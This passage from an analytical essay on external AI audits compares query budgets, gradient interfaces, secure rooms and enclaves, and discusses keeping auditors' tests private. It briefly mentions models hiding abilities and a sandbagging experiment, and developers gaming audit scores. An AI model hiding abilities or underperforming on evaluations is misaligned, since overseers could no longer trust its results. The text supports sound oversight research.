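If the auditor uses the queries only to compute finite differences around one input, the resulting estimate reveals nearly the same information as the exact gradient, with some added error. The company therefore has to run far more computation than if it had provided the gradient directly, while keeping almost no additional information secret.

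A company also has to consider that a dishonest auditor could use the same query budget to copy the model. In the experiments by Milli and colleagues on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, one gradient query helped someone copying the model about as much as ten ordinary queries. The 3,073 queries needed to estimate one gradient could instead go to 3,073 different photographs, which would help a copier about as much as 300 returned gradients. The figure is about 30 for the small convolutional network on the same photographs and about 8 for the one on handwritten digits. These ratios are rough and apply only to the accuracy levels in those experiments, but a company worried about copying should probably prefer returning a few gradients to granting a query budget large enough to estimate them.

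The company could reply that rounding its scores makes estimated gradients less accurate, but rounding also hurts honest auditors, and the company could round returned gradients just as easily. It could also object that it already has an interface for queries, while one for gradients would take work to build. That objection is fair from a small lender with an old system, but less persuasive from a frontier developer, whose software computes gradients throughout training.

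If auditors get enough queries to recover a model's gradients, trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the gradients themselves. It is still a good reason to limit the number of queries or gradients they get. A company that allows only a few hundred queries to a large image classifier discloses less, but the auditor can't recover much of the gradient. Gradient recovery therefore weakens the case for white-box access only if some query budget is large enough to be useful and small enough to keep the model secret, and for many models no such budget exists.

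### Ways to provide more access

Several arrangements fall between a public API and a copy of the weights, and they differ in what the auditor can do and who can watch the audit.

| Arrangement | Input gradients | Activations and fine-tuning | Can the developer see the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher query limits with full scores | Estimated | No | Yes |
| Interface that returns input gradients | Exact | No | Yes |
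| Interface that runs the auditor's code | Exact | Yes | Yes |
| Secure room at the developer's offices | Exact | Yes | Usually |
| Protected hardware | Exact, in principle | Yes, in principle | Only the code, in the best-known trial |

**Higher query limits with full scores** are the easiest to arrange. Goyal and colleagues see room to negotiate, because a company that will not open its model may still offer more data or computing power. This can be a fair exchange for a model with few input features, but more queries to a language model only give better measurements of how it responds to text.

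An interface that returns input gradients saves computation and removes estimation error. An auditor could use it to run integrated gradients or a gradient-guided attack on a closed image classifier. The auditor would have to trust the returned gradients or check them by making a sample of small changes to the input. The interface would not help with tests that require fine-tuning the model or reading its activations.

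An interface that runs the auditor's code, known as de facto white-box access, allows every test that direct access to the weights would. In one version, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model, develops tests on it, and then submits them to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such an interface is hard to make both flexible and secure. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. They therefore suggest a process in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone else decides.

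A secure room lets auditors work with the weights on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also argue that auditors bound by confidentiality rules may be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The comparison to nuclear inspections is reasonable, but those inspectors are backed by treaties, while METR's researchers at OpenAI could not even query the main model they were investigating. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may not have enough staff with the right experience to run these safeguards, and suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison to reduce the work.

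Together, these options make it plausible that developers can provide much deeper access at an acceptable risk. This is not yet proven for the largest models, since most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Keeping the auditor's tests private

Most of these safeguards protect only the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that the auditor needs protection too. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, and one that knows the scoring method could improve the score without fixing the problem. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and changed how they ran. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and it controls the system.

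The paper defines the privacy problem using sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists if P_M and R_E overlap. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R_M.

A gradient audit of a lender fits this definition. The lender's weights are in P_M, and anything that reveals them may be in R_E. The auditor wants to hide which applicants and features it is investigating, so these are in P_E. But the lender wants assurance that the auditor is not copying the model, and the simplest way to get it is to read the queries, which puts the queries in R_M.

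Estimating gradients from queries reveals more about the audit to the lender than requesting them directly. The lender can tell from thousands of near-copies of one application exactly which decision the auditor is studying, while a request for one gradient reveals a single application among many. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers might one day automatically detect attempts to extract a model by their systematic pattern of queries. Gradient estimation also uses systematic queries, so such a detector could easily block an honest auditor.

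Bucknall and colleagues sketch three solutions but no finished protocol. One is a trusted intermediary that could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. In a gradient audit, it could run the model on the auditor's cases and return the attributions. Using an intermediary needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Another is cryptography, which might eventually make it possible to prove that a developer is not recording an auditor's queries, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work that does this.

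Their other suggestion is a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs only approved code on data neither side can read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The enclave held Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions, and it produced certificates proving that it ran only code both had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions themselves.

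The trial ran a question-and-answer test, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the set-up revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Computing gradients in an enclave would also need more memory than running such a test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of hardware as very promising, but at the time it was unknown whether the hardware could handle models with billions of parameters.

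Some people might prefer auditors to disclose their methods. After the evaluator now called METR tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped more if it had known the details of the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback, but they argue that a developer can provide much of the same help by giving the auditor more access and information, and that an accreditation scheme could check the quality of private audits.

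### A credit model and a frontier language model

Suppose one auditor examines a lender's credit model that takes 20 numerical inputs, and another examines a frontier language model that may have a hidden ability to help with cyberattacks.

The credit auditor wants to know why the lender refused 1,000 applicants and whether small differences between applicants affect the outcome unfairly. With full scores, forward differences take 21,000 queries, or just under six hours at one query a second. If the lender uses a sigmoid of a weighted sum, the auditor can work out the whole formula from the first applicant's 21 queries, so refusing to return gradients keeps nothing about the formula secret. If the lender uses a random forest, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the auditor will learn more from testing realistic changes, such as another $1,000 of income, than from white-box gradients.

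Here the argument from recovery mostly succeeds, but the auditor needs full scores, a free choice of queries, and some assurance that the answers come from the model used on customers. White-box access is still useful for other tasks, such as tracing a bias to particular training records or proving that a fairness limit holds for every possible applicant. Whether the audit includes such a proof depends largely on whether the law presumes that the lender complies.

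A larger query budget will not let the language model's auditor recover its embedding gradients, because prompts and replies do not determine them. Even an exact input gradient would not show whether the model has the suspected ability, because it describes only how one output responds to small changes in one prompt. Fine-tuning is a more direct test, and it brought out the hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment.

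An interface for input gradients would still help this auditor search for prompts that unlock the ability, but it would need more careful design than the lender's. If each token's embedding has 4,096 values, the gradient for a 1,000-token prompt contains about 4.1 million numbers, and counting them reveals the model's width, which Carlini and colleagues had to work out from queries. The developer could hide the width by returning one attribution per token, or 1,000 numbers. These would show which parts of the prompt mattered but not which replacement tokens to try next, so they would help little with the search.

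The developer could solve this by running the auditor's search on its own servers and returning only the prompts it finds and the model's replies. It could also run fine-tuning and measure activations for the auditor in the same way, without releasing the weights. Protecting the weights matters more here than for the lender because a stolen frontier model could do much more harm. The auditor would have to trust the developer to run the right code on the right model, or use an intermediary or protected hardware to check. When an auditor suspects a hidden ability, permission to run these tests is considerably more useful than a higher query limit.
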